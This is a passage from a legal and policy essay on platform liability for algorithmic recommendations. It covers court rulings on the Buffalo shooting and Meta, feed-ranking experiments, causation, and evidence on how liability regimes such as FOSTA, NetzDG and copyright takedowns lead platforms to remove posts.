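Halligan gave several reasons for her vote:

- Gendron had planned the attack painstakingly, and it was extraordinarily violent.
- She knew of no court that had held that provocative content proximately caused a violent crime.
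- If a correlation between using a platform and one user's crime were enough, liability would be extremely broad.
- The plaintiffs acknowledged that racist content was a necessary link in the chain.

But Halligan agreed with the dissenters that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged a wrongful, addictive design, so four of the seven judges accepted that part of the theory. She had little doubt that a plaintiff could connect such a design with young users' mental health. She also doubted that the court's 2011 precedent, which protects a publisher's "traditional editorial functions", does much to settle whether modern platforms are performing those functions. That doubt applies most obviously to a feed that software assembles for one person. The Knight Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) had urged the judges to keep recommendation algorithms within Section 230 unless a platform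 contributes to the illegality by more than amplification, but the majority left that question open.

Judge Jenny Rivera, writing for the three dissenters, would have let the case continue. She thought juries should decide whether the prevalence of mass shootings had put the companies on notice that defective products could trigger such violence, according to *Social media companies not liable for Buffalo mass shooting* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dunya News. The dissenters also cited Gendron's diary, in which he called himself an online "addict" whose mental health had "seriously degraded".

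New York precedent gives Rivera some support. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), a driver who had missed his epilepsy medication had a seizure and crashed into a poorly protected roadworks site, injuring a worker. The Court of Appeals upheld the contractor's liability because a car entering the site was foreseeable even if the seizure was not, and it said juries should usually decide such questions. An app designer has much less reason to expect a planned racist massacre than a road contractor has to expect a car entering the site. Even so, the majority may have been too quick to decide the question as a matter of law, before anyone had seen evidence of what the companies knew.

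Even so, the plaintiffs would probably have struggled at trial. The New York Attorney General's 2022 report on the attack traced Gendron's radicalisation chiefly to 4chan, an anonymous message board that does not personalise what it shows. A jury would have had to find that he would not have attacked without Instagram's or YouTube's recommendations, although he saw much of the worst material on 4chan.

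Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had already made a similar distinction in the federal litigation over social media addiction. Her *MDL 3047 First Order re School District Complaint*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, let most of the school districts' claims proceed but excluded harms that resulted from third parties' unforeseeable acts. As of 24 November, the Buffalo plaintiffs' lawyers were considering their options. The ruling on Meta, Google and Reddit rests on New York's law of causation, so the U.S. Supreme Court would have little to review.

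### Whether ranking changes what people see

Courts need to know whether ranking systematically shows people harmful posts more often than they would otherwise see them. Researchers test this by auditing platforms, which means recording what the software shows to real users or dummy accounts.

In February 2023 Milli, Carroll, Wang and colleagues collected posts from the personalised timelines of 806 Twitter users and compared them with the newest posts from accounts the same people followed (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content...*, 2025). By the users' own ratings, 62 per cent of the political posts the algorithm chose expressed anger, against 52 per cent in the chronological set, and 46 per cent expressed hostility to the other side, against 38 per cent. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall but not its political posts, which undermines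 the common defence that engagement ranking gives people what they want, at least in politics.

For *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), Ibrahim, Jang, Aldahoul and colleagues ran 323 audits of TikTok with dummy accounts over 27 weeks of the 2024 American election campaign. They trained each account by having it watch videos favouring one party and then recorded its For You page. Republican-trained accounts received about 11.8 per cent more videos matching their politics than Democratic-trained accounts did. Dummy accounts can't show how many real teenagers receive such a feed, and a skew can reflect what people upload as well as how the software ranks it.

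Evidence from YouTube is a reason not to assume that recommendations lead people to extremism. Chen, Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues (2023) tracked the browsing of about 1,200 Americans for *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*. Viewing of extremist channels was concentrated in a small group who already scored high on racial and gender resentment, and who often subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites. For those viewers, the recommender system mostly reinforced a choice they had already made.

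Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one can reduce some kinds of objectionable content and increase others. During the 2020 American election, Meta let academics experiment on consenting users. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues, 2023) reports that users who were switched from ranked feeds to chronological ones spent much less time on the platforms and saw less uncivil content on Facebook. They also saw more political material and more posts from untrustworthy sources. A plaintiff who says that ranking exposed her to a harmful post therefore has to specify what the platform should have shown instead, and show that the alternative would have made a difference for her.

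### Whether exposure changes attitudes

Five sets of experiments have tested whether changing a feed changes what people think. One is the chronological-feed experiment by Guess and colleagues. In another part of the Meta project, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle, Thorson and colleagues showed Facebook users fewer posts from people and pages that shared their politics. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu, Savas and colleagues built a video site resembling YouTube, with real videos.

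The other two studies concern X, and their researchers did not need the company's help. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues used a browser extension that moved certain posts up or down the feed. A language model identified the posts, which expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (*Nature*, 2026), Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues assigned people to X's ranked or chronological feed.

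| Experiment | Platform and sample | Treatment | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | 23,391 Facebook and 21,373 Instagram users, 2020 | Newest posts first, for three months | No significant change in polarisation or political knowledge |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 Facebook users, 2020 | About a third less like-minded content, for three months | No measurable change on eight measures |
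| Liu and colleagues | Nearly 9,000 people in four experiments on a YouTube-like site | Slanted or balanced recommendations, in short sessions | Limited effects on views about policy |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 X users, 2024 | Hostile partisan posts moved up or down, for ten days | More than 2 points on a 100-point scale of feeling towards the other party |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 X users in the US, 2023 | Ranked or chronological feed, for seven weeks | Switching to the ranked feed made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans favour; switching away had no comparable effect |

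The results conflict less than they seem to. Guess and colleagues changed the whole ranking, which reduced some kinds of bad content and increased others, so opposite effects could have cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues changed only how many hostile posts people saw. Feelings towards the other party cooled when people saw more of these posts and warmed when they saw fewer. They estimated that the shift equals about three years of change in how Americans feel about the opposing party.

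Gauthier and colleagues' findings may also explain why switching off the algorithm had so little effect in 2020. They found that X's ranked feed promoted conservative posts and led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after returning to a chronological feed. A ranked feed that someone has used for years may therefore still influence what they see after they switch it off. This could limit the remedies in Meta's settlement with the American states, which let teenagers turn off personalisation but leave in place the accounts they already follow.

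A further objection to the Meta results is that the researchers compared the chronological feed with an unusually careful ranked one. Bagchi, Menczer, Lundquist and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, showed that Facebook's emergency changes to its ranking around the 2020 election cut users' exposure to untrustworthy news by about a quarter.

All five experiments changed what individual readers saw while the people writing the posts went on as before. That limits what the experiments can show about the Rohingya case, where the plaintiffs alleged that Facebook's ranking also changed what people wrote. Researchers could test that claim only by changing the feeds of a whole community, so that its authors received different rewards for their posts.

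### Whether exposure leads to violence or self-harm

Researchers cannot ethically assign teenagers to a feed of self-harm videos to see whether they hurt themselves, so the evidence comes from natural experiments and individual cases. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2021) found that when anti-refugee posts on Facebook rose, attacks on refugees in Germany rose more in towns with heavy Facebook use. The link weakened when local internet failures or Facebook outages cut people off. In *Social Media and Xenophobia*, Bursztyn, Egorov, Enikolopov and colleagues (2019) found that the spread of VK, a Russian social network, increased ethnic hate crimes, but only in cities where nationalist parties were already popular.

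This is the best evidence that social media can contribute to violence. It doesn't isolate the effect of recommendations, because an outage cuts off private messages, group pages and search along with the ranked feed. A platform could cite it to argue that hosting and messaging were enough to cause the harm.

The evidence on mood also measures the effect of giving up the whole service, not just its recommendations. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow, Wittenbrink and colleagues (2025) paid people to deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the 2020 election. An index of happiness, anxiety and depression improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users. Both improvements are small compared with how much people's scores vary, and mild unhappiness is much less serious than suicide.

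Unlike the experiments, the inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a fourteen-year-old in London, had a record of what one particular child saw before she died. She died in 2017, and in 2022 the coroner heard evidence that about 2,100 of the 16,300 posts she had saved, liked or shared on Instagram in her last six months concerned suicide, self-harm or depression. He found that algorithms had supplied some of the material without her asking for it, and concluded that what she saw online had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". An English coroner does not decide liability, and his test is less demanding than the one an American plaintiff would face.

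### From averages to one person

Lawyers in cases about drugs and chemicals separate general causation, whether a substance can cause an illness, from specific causation, whether it caused a particular patient's illness. Experiments on feeds mostly address general causation, by measuring average effects.

A study can find an average effect near zero even when a feed puts a few people in serious danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that a feed raises the risk of a rare act of self-harm from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. If researchers randomly gave the feed to 10,000 people and withheld it from another 10,000, they would expect 0.3 cases in the first group and 0.1 in the second. The likeliest result is no cases in either group and a report of no detectable effect. Yet among all the users of that feed who harmed themselves, two out of three would not have done so without it. A null result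 from a study of that size therefore does not rebut a bereaved parent's claim that the feed contributed to her child's death.

An average effect also cannot prove that a feed harmed a particular plaintiff. The 2-point shift that Piccardi and colleagues measured could mean that everyone moved two points, or that one person in ten moved twenty and the rest did not move. Even if a feed triples the risk of a harm, one victim in three would have suffered it anyway, and a statistical study cannot identify which ones.

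Specific causation depends on evidence about the individual user. A court needs to know whether the user searched for the material or received it without asking, how their viewing changed after the recommendations began, and what else was happening in their life. If the platform kept the data, it could rerun its ranking with different weights to estimate what the user would have seen instead.

Tawainna Anderson's case is much stronger than the Buffalo plaintiffs' on these points. She can point to one video that her daughter did not request and died imitating, and if TikTok knew of earlier deaths, it could have foreseen the result. Gendron was an adult who planned a massacre, whereas Anderson's daughter was a ten-year-old copying a dare, much as one would expect at that age, so the girl's choice is a weak reason to break the causal chain.

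## How platforms respond to the threat of liability

A platform that fears a lawsuit over a post can protect itself by suppressing the post, even if it is lawful. Justice Brennan predicted in *Smith v. California* that booksellers would do this, and Chief Judge Wilkinson predicted in *Zeran* that platforms would. Researchers have since collected evidence on these predictions, but most of it concerns posts that platforms delete rather than posts they stop recommending.

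### The cost of carrying one lawful post

A platform can have a financial incentive to remove a truthful post even if it would win any lawsuit over it. Suppose a diner truthfully posts that a restaurant gave her food poisoning, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that the restaurant will sue the platform. The platform would win, but it would spend $50,000 on legal fees it could not recover. The post's expected legal cost is $50,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 5 cents. If the post earns 1 cent in advertising, the platform is 4 cents better off without it. Other diners may find the warning very useful, but the platform earns nothing from that and has no financial reason to consider it.

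Given these figures, the platform should suppress any post worth 1 cent to it that has more than a one-in-five-million chance of causing a lawsuit. Nobody can estimate such odds for a single post, so in practice a platform would act on a whole category of posts, such as accusations against named businesses.

If a platform can be liable only for recommending a post, it can demote the diner's warning instead of deleting it. Demotion does less harm to the diner, but it also costs the platform less, because another post takes the warning's place in the feed. If the warning would earn 1 cent and its replacement earns 0.9 cents, demotion costs the platform only 0.1 cents, and the platform would save money by demoting any post with more than a one-in-fifty-million chance of a $50,000 lawsuit. Liability for recommending could therefore lead a platform to suppress posts with a tenth of the risk that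 would make deletion worthwhile, and the people who wrote them would be less likely to notice.

Apart from liability, a platform's decision to remove posts can depend on how users will react. Users may leave a platform that deletes too much, which favours keeping posts up, but abusive posts may drive away people who would otherwise have written something.

### What a lawsuit costs

The $50,000 in the example is realistic for a case that a platform wins early. The *Primer* from Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, gives estimates based on interviews with lawyers who handle these cases. The estimates date from 2019, and Engine's *Startups, Content Moderation, and Section 230* confirmed them as of 2021.

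| Stage | Estimated cost to the platform |
|---|---|
| Answering a threatening letter | Up to $3,000 or more |
| Asking the judge to dismiss the suit at the start | $15,000 to $80,000 |
| Asking for an early ruling on undisputed facts | $15,000 to more than $150,000 |
| Continuing through discovery, when each side must hand over documents | $100,000 to more than $500,000 |

Engine wants to keep Section 230, and most of the lawyers could only guess at the cost of discovery, but the order of the stages is not in doubt. Section 230 lets a platform end a lawsuit at the second stage, before discovery. The platform still has legal bills, because American defendants usually pay their own lawyers even when they win.

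These costs weigh much more heavily on small companies, because legal fees are not lower for smaller clients. Meta took in $500,000 about every 80 seconds in 2025. Cistulli (2026) argues that broad cuts to Section 230 would therefore fall disproportionately on startups, including those that build products with generative AI.

### California v. Meta

In August 2026 a federal appeals court made it harder for platforms to avoid the kind of liability in the fourth row of the table. Meta had asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to dismiss claims by states and school districts over addictive design. She let most of them continue, though she called Section 230 "a fairly significant limitation" on them. Meta appealed immediately, before trial.

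American courts normally hear one appeal, at the end of a case. They make an exception if a ruling conclusively settles an important question separate from the merits and an appeal after the trial would come too late to protect the right at stake. In the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), Judge Jacqueline Nguyen held that Meta met none of these conditions. Her main reason was that Section 230 provides a defence to liability, not a right to avoid trial, so a court can still uphold it after the trial.

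Meta relied on a sentence in Section 230 that "no cause of action may be brought and no liability may be imposed" under inconsistent state laws. It argued that the first half would be redundant if the law protected platforms only from liability. Nguyen replied that "cause of action" might cover suits that seek a court order instead of money, and that Congress may have repeated itself to be safe. She wrote that Congress is explicit when it wants to spare defendants a trial, citing an antitrust exemption that mentions the "cost, burden, and risk of discovery and trial". The Tenth Circuit had also concluded in 2016 that Section 230 protects platforms from liability but not from trial.

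In the 2008 Roommates.com case, the full Ninth Circuit wrote that Section 230 must protect websites from "having to fight costly and protracted legal battles" and warned of "death by ten thousand duck-bites". Mike Masnick took up the latter phrase in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), where he argues that the threat of litigation alone would lead many sites to remove posts.

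Masnick's title overstates the change. Trial judges can still dismiss a suit at the start, and they can give a platform permission to appeal early. Meta asked Gonzalez Rogers for that permission after an earlier ruling, and she refused. The Ninth Circuit had never decided that platforms could appeal without it. The August ruling therefore matters when a trial judge wrongly rejects a Section 230 defence and then refuses to let the platform appeal early.

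Suppose, as another invented example, that a motion to dismiss costs $40,000 and judges wrongly deny one in five. If the platform could correct the mistake with an immediate appeal costing $60,000, its average cost per suit would be $40,000 + 0.2 × $60,000, or $52,000. If it instead had to spend another $260,000 on discovery and later stages, the average would be $92,000. At a one-in-a-million chance of a lawsuit, the expected cost of carrying a post is 5.2 cents with an immediate appeal and 9.2 cents without one. A post that earns 1 cent is not worth carrying in either case, but one that earns 7 cents is worth carrying only if the platform can appeal immediately.

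Lawsuits are expensive for plaintiffs too, and an immediate appeal can halt their case for a year or more. Nguyen quoted an earlier warning about defendants "saddling [their] opponent with cost and delay". *Up in Smoke*, an article on the *Nebraska Law Review*'s website, compares the platforms with the tobacco companies, which made lawsuits so expensive that plaintiffs' lawyers ran out of money. Documents from those suits later helped other plaintiffs win. Discovery is thus the stage that platforms most want to avoid and the stage where an injured person can learn what a company knew about its recommender system.

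The panel also refused to postpone the states' trial against Meta. Some 2,400 federal suits could go ahead, according to *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026). Meta settled with the states 16 days after the ruling, but it could easily have settled anyway, given the size of the penalties the states were seeking.

### Copyright notices

Copyright complaints show how American platforms act when they can lose their protection from liability by ignoring a notice. For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen platforms and senders of notices. Most of the platforms said they removed material when they were unsure about a complaint, and four said they removed everything they received complaints about. One platform that reviewed difficult cases described each decision to reject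 a notice as "betting the company".

The penalties make platforms cautious. A copyright owner can claim up to $150,000 for each work, while someone who sends a false notice owes only the losses the victim can prove. Users rarely contest a removal, and only one respondent received more than a handful of counter-notices a year. Platforms said users found the notices frightening, knew little copyright law and did not want to identify themselves. Even a successful counter-notice can come too late. In October 2008, weeks before the presidential election, YouTube took down several of John McCain's campaign videos after copyright complaints.

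Platforms with fewer notices and loyal communities were more willing to reject doubtful complaints, or to ask the sender to withdraw them, because they depended on their users' goodwill. The one-cent example would lead to the same result if deleting a post lost the platform a valued user as well as a little advertising revenue.

Urban and her colleagues also examined the notices themselves. They drew a random sample from 108 million requests made over six months, mostly to Google's web search, and law students checked each sampled request by hand. Nearly 30 per cent were of questionable validity. One in 25 targeted material that did not match the work the sender claimed to own. One in 14 raised a question of fair use, the rule that permits some copying for purposes such as criticism. In a separate sample of requests to Google's image search, 70 per cent raised serious questions, but one person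 had sent more than half of that sample.

The 30 per cent figure comes from an assessment of removal requests. People often cite it as a rate of wrongful removal, but the researchers did not establish how many lawful items were removed. Some requests concerned websites that had already closed, so granting them removed nothing, and a possible fair use may turn out to be ordinary infringement. *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that the notices cannot represent the whole system because they went mainly to Google. Google helped pay for the research, though the researchers say it had no influence on the work. The interviews, which covered many companies, are better evidence that platforms remove material when in doubt.

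### Flawed notices in India

A researcher can test over-removal more directly by sending a platform a flawed complaint and seeing what it does. Dara (2011) did this in *Intermediary Liability in India*, shortly after the Indian government introduced rules that required platforms to disable unlawful material within 36 hours of a complaint. Dara sent deliberately flawed notices to seven well-known search engines and hosts, which he did not name in the report. In one, he asked a search engine to drop three results for "online gambling" on the ground that they encouraged gambling.

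Six of the seven platforms Dara studied removed more than they should have. Dara concluded that some lacked the legal expertise to assess a complaint, while others saved their lawyers' time for commercially important material. The takedown rules did not require a platform to tell the author about a complaint, and they gave the author no way to have the material restored.

Seven companies are too few to yield a reliable rate, and the experiment did not measure how often real people send such notices. But the companies did not know they were being tested, so their behaviour is better evidence than interview answers. A restaurant that wanted the diner's truthful warning removed could have sent a similar notice.

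### FOSTA

In April 2018 Congress narrowed Section 230 for the first time to expose platforms to more liability for what users post. The Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA) removed the immunity from federal civil suits and state prosecutions over sex trafficking, meaning commercial sex that involves children, force, fraud or coercion. The act also made it a federal crime to run a platform with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, with up to 25 years in prison for aggravated offences. This crime extends well beyond trafficking to cover prostitution by adults who sell sex by choice.

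Platforms reacted before anyone could enforce the law. The classified advertising site Craigslist closed its American personals section on 23 March, two days after the Senate vote and before the bill became law. According to Olanrewaju (2025), in *The Impact of a Bad [Flawed] Internet Law*, written for the campaign group Fight for the Future, Reddit began deleting content pre-emptively and Google removed adult material from users' Drive accounts. An escort review site blocked American visitors until December 2019.

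Federal prosecutors then rarely charged anyone with the new crime. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted one prosecution by March 2021 (*Sex Trafficking*, 2021). No court had ordered a defendant to compensate victims under the provision, and a judge had dismissed the only civil suit. Prosecutors told the auditors that they had seldom used the law because it was new and older statutes worked well. The platforms were therefore responding to possible liability, which is an example of a chilling effect.

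It is harder to say how much of the wider disruption FOSTA caused. On 6 April, five days before the law took effect, federal agents seized Backpage, the largest site for buying and selling sex. GAO found that many platforms moved abroad, that the market split among smaller sites and that investigators had more trouble gathering evidence, but it could not attribute these changes to one event or the other. Craigslist's decision is the clearest case of FOSTA's effect, because it came before the seizure. But Craigslist had also closed its "adult" section in 2010, when its immunity was intact, under pressure from 17 state attorneys general, and advertisers had moved to Backpage.

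There is some evidence that the law achieved part of its purpose. *Can Platform Accountability Reduce Sex Trafficking?*, a draft paper by Zeng, Chen and colleagues, compares the prices that buyers reported on review sites before and after March 2018. Prices for the youngest group of sellers rose by 7 to 17 per cent relative to those for older sellers, which the researchers interpret as a sign that fewer minors were for sale. But reviewers could not list anyone as under 18, so the researchers had to infer which sellers might be minors. They also found that two surviving advertising sites had added or tightened rules against trafficking. Earlier work by Zeng found that the closure of Backpage and Craigslist's personals did not change the number of trafficking cases.

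The harm to adult sex workers is better documented, though mostly by people who oppose the law. Hacking//Hustling, a collective that includes sex workers, studied people who worked online and on the street. According to The Daily Dot, 21 per cent of respondents could no longer reach safety resources they had used, such as lists of violent clients. Those lists were lawful speech that might have prevented assaults. Like GAO, the collective could not separate the effects of FOSTA from those of the seizure of Backpage. Brookings nevertheless concluded from several studies that the law had probably put sex workers at greater risk.

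Platforms' response to FOSTA is weak evidence of how they would respond to a law aimed at recommending content. FOSTA penalised running a platform in a certain way, so Craigslist could not have protected itself by ranking personal ads lower or showing them only to people who searched for them.

### Germany's NetzDG

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, covered many more kinds of post. It took full effect in January 2018 and applied to platforms with more than two million registered users in Germany. They had 24 hours after a complaint to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts and usually a week to remove other unlawful ones, and they faced fines of up to €50 million for systematic failures. The DSA has since largely replaced it.

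In their first reports, covering the first half of 2018, YouTube said it had removed about 27 per cent of the items that people reported under the law, Facebook 21 per cent and Twitter 11 per cent. Critics had predicted that platforms would delete whatever anyone complained about. The design of the penalty probably helped, because a platform risked a fine for a pattern of failures, not for one mistaken decision to leave a post up. The one-cent calculation gives a platform much less reason to delete a post when no single post can lead to a $50,000 bill.

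The reports have gaps. Facebook's figure covers only 1,704 posts, because most users complained through its ordinary reporting tool. In 2019 the German authorities fined the company €2 million for incomplete reporting. The percentages also do not show whether platforms removed the right posts.

*Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), by the think tank The Future of Free Speech, assessed the legality of comments that had disappeared from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden. Of the deleted German comments, 99.7 per cent on Facebook and 98.9 per cent on YouTube were lawful.

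Those numbers cannot measure NetzDG's effect. Platforms forbid much lawful material, such as spam and insults, under their own rules, and page owners can delete comments too. In Sweden, which had no law with NetzDG's deadlines, the great majority of deleted comments were also lawful. To isolate the law's effect, a researcher would need the same measurement from before 2018.

*The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, by Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz, compares the periods before and after Germany's NetzDG law and finds that posts became less hateful. Attacks on refugees also fell more in places where far-right use of Facebook had been heavier, by about 1 per cent for each standard deviation of that use. This small reduction in a serious crime should be weighed against any lawful posts that platforms deleted.

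### Users who fall silent and users who speak up

A threat can also keep people from speaking before a platform does anything. For *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (2017), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney asked more than 1,200 American adults how they would react to hypothetical situations. Personally receiving a legal notice and learning of government surveillance had the strongest chilling effects. Women and younger people were more likely to say they would hold back.

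A platform that passes complaints on to authors sends them the kind of letter that Penney's respondents said would deter them. However, people's predictions about their own behavior are weak evidence of what they would do, and users may never receive a letter under a law that makes the platform liable.

However, women in Penney's study said that a law against online harassment would make them more willing to share things online. This fits X's report that abuse leads its users to censor themselves.

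The number of deleted posts measures only part of liability's effect on speech. Suppose a platform responds to complaints by deleting 80 threats and 20 lawful posts. If people the threats had scared away then write 50 lawful posts, the platform carries 30 more lawful posts than before. The people who wrote the 20 deleted lawful posts still have a legitimate grievance, and a government that cared only about the total could excuse a good deal of censorship. But anyone who opposes liability because it reduces speech has to count the 50 new posts as well.

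### The scarcity of evidence on recommending

None of these researchers measured what happens when a platform can be liable for recommending a post but not for hosting it. The closest evidence is the large copyright sample, because a search engine that grants a removal request removes a link from its results while the page stays online. But the choice there was whether to list the page, whereas a recommender system can move a post down by any amount.

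Reports of demotion come mainly from people who suspect it has happened to them. In a filing to the Federal Trade Commission, the Woodhull Freedom Foundation (2025), which campaigns for sexual freedom, cited a survey in which 78.2 per cent of sex workers said that platforms had removed them. A significant number also reported "shadow banning", in which a platform hides or demotes someone's posts without telling them. Melissa Ditmore and colleagues also found in a national survey that platforms often removed sex workers or limited their access, according to *Deplatforming puts sex workers at risk, study says* (2024). Demotion is harder for users to confirm than removal because they can only guess why a post drew few views. Platforms might also demote sexual material to satisfy advertisers rather than to avoid lawsuits.

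The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users a reason when they remove or demote a post, and online platforms above a certain size must send these statements to a public database. In *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs analysed 156 million statements from the database's first two months in late 2023. TikTok reported more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X did. Both companies faced the same legal duties, so the gap must come largely from their policies and how they count decisions.

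The database does not contain the posts, so nobody can tell from it alone how many were lawful. Platforms also attribute most of their decisions to their own terms and conditions rather than to illegality. A company that deletes a lawful accusation for fear of a lawsuit can record the post as a breach of its rules.

Two recent court rulings make better tests possible. Since *Anderson v. TikTok* in August 2024, platforms have faced more risk for recommending posts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware than in New York. Researchers could compare what dummy accounts in those states receive, though a company that runs one feed for the whole country may have changed it everywhere or not at all. They could also compare demotions in the database before and after the *Coyote System* ruling of June 2026. If European platforms now fear liability for ranking, demotions might have increased, particularly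 for posts that accuse people of crimes. Researchers would have to rule out a change in how the companies label their decisions.
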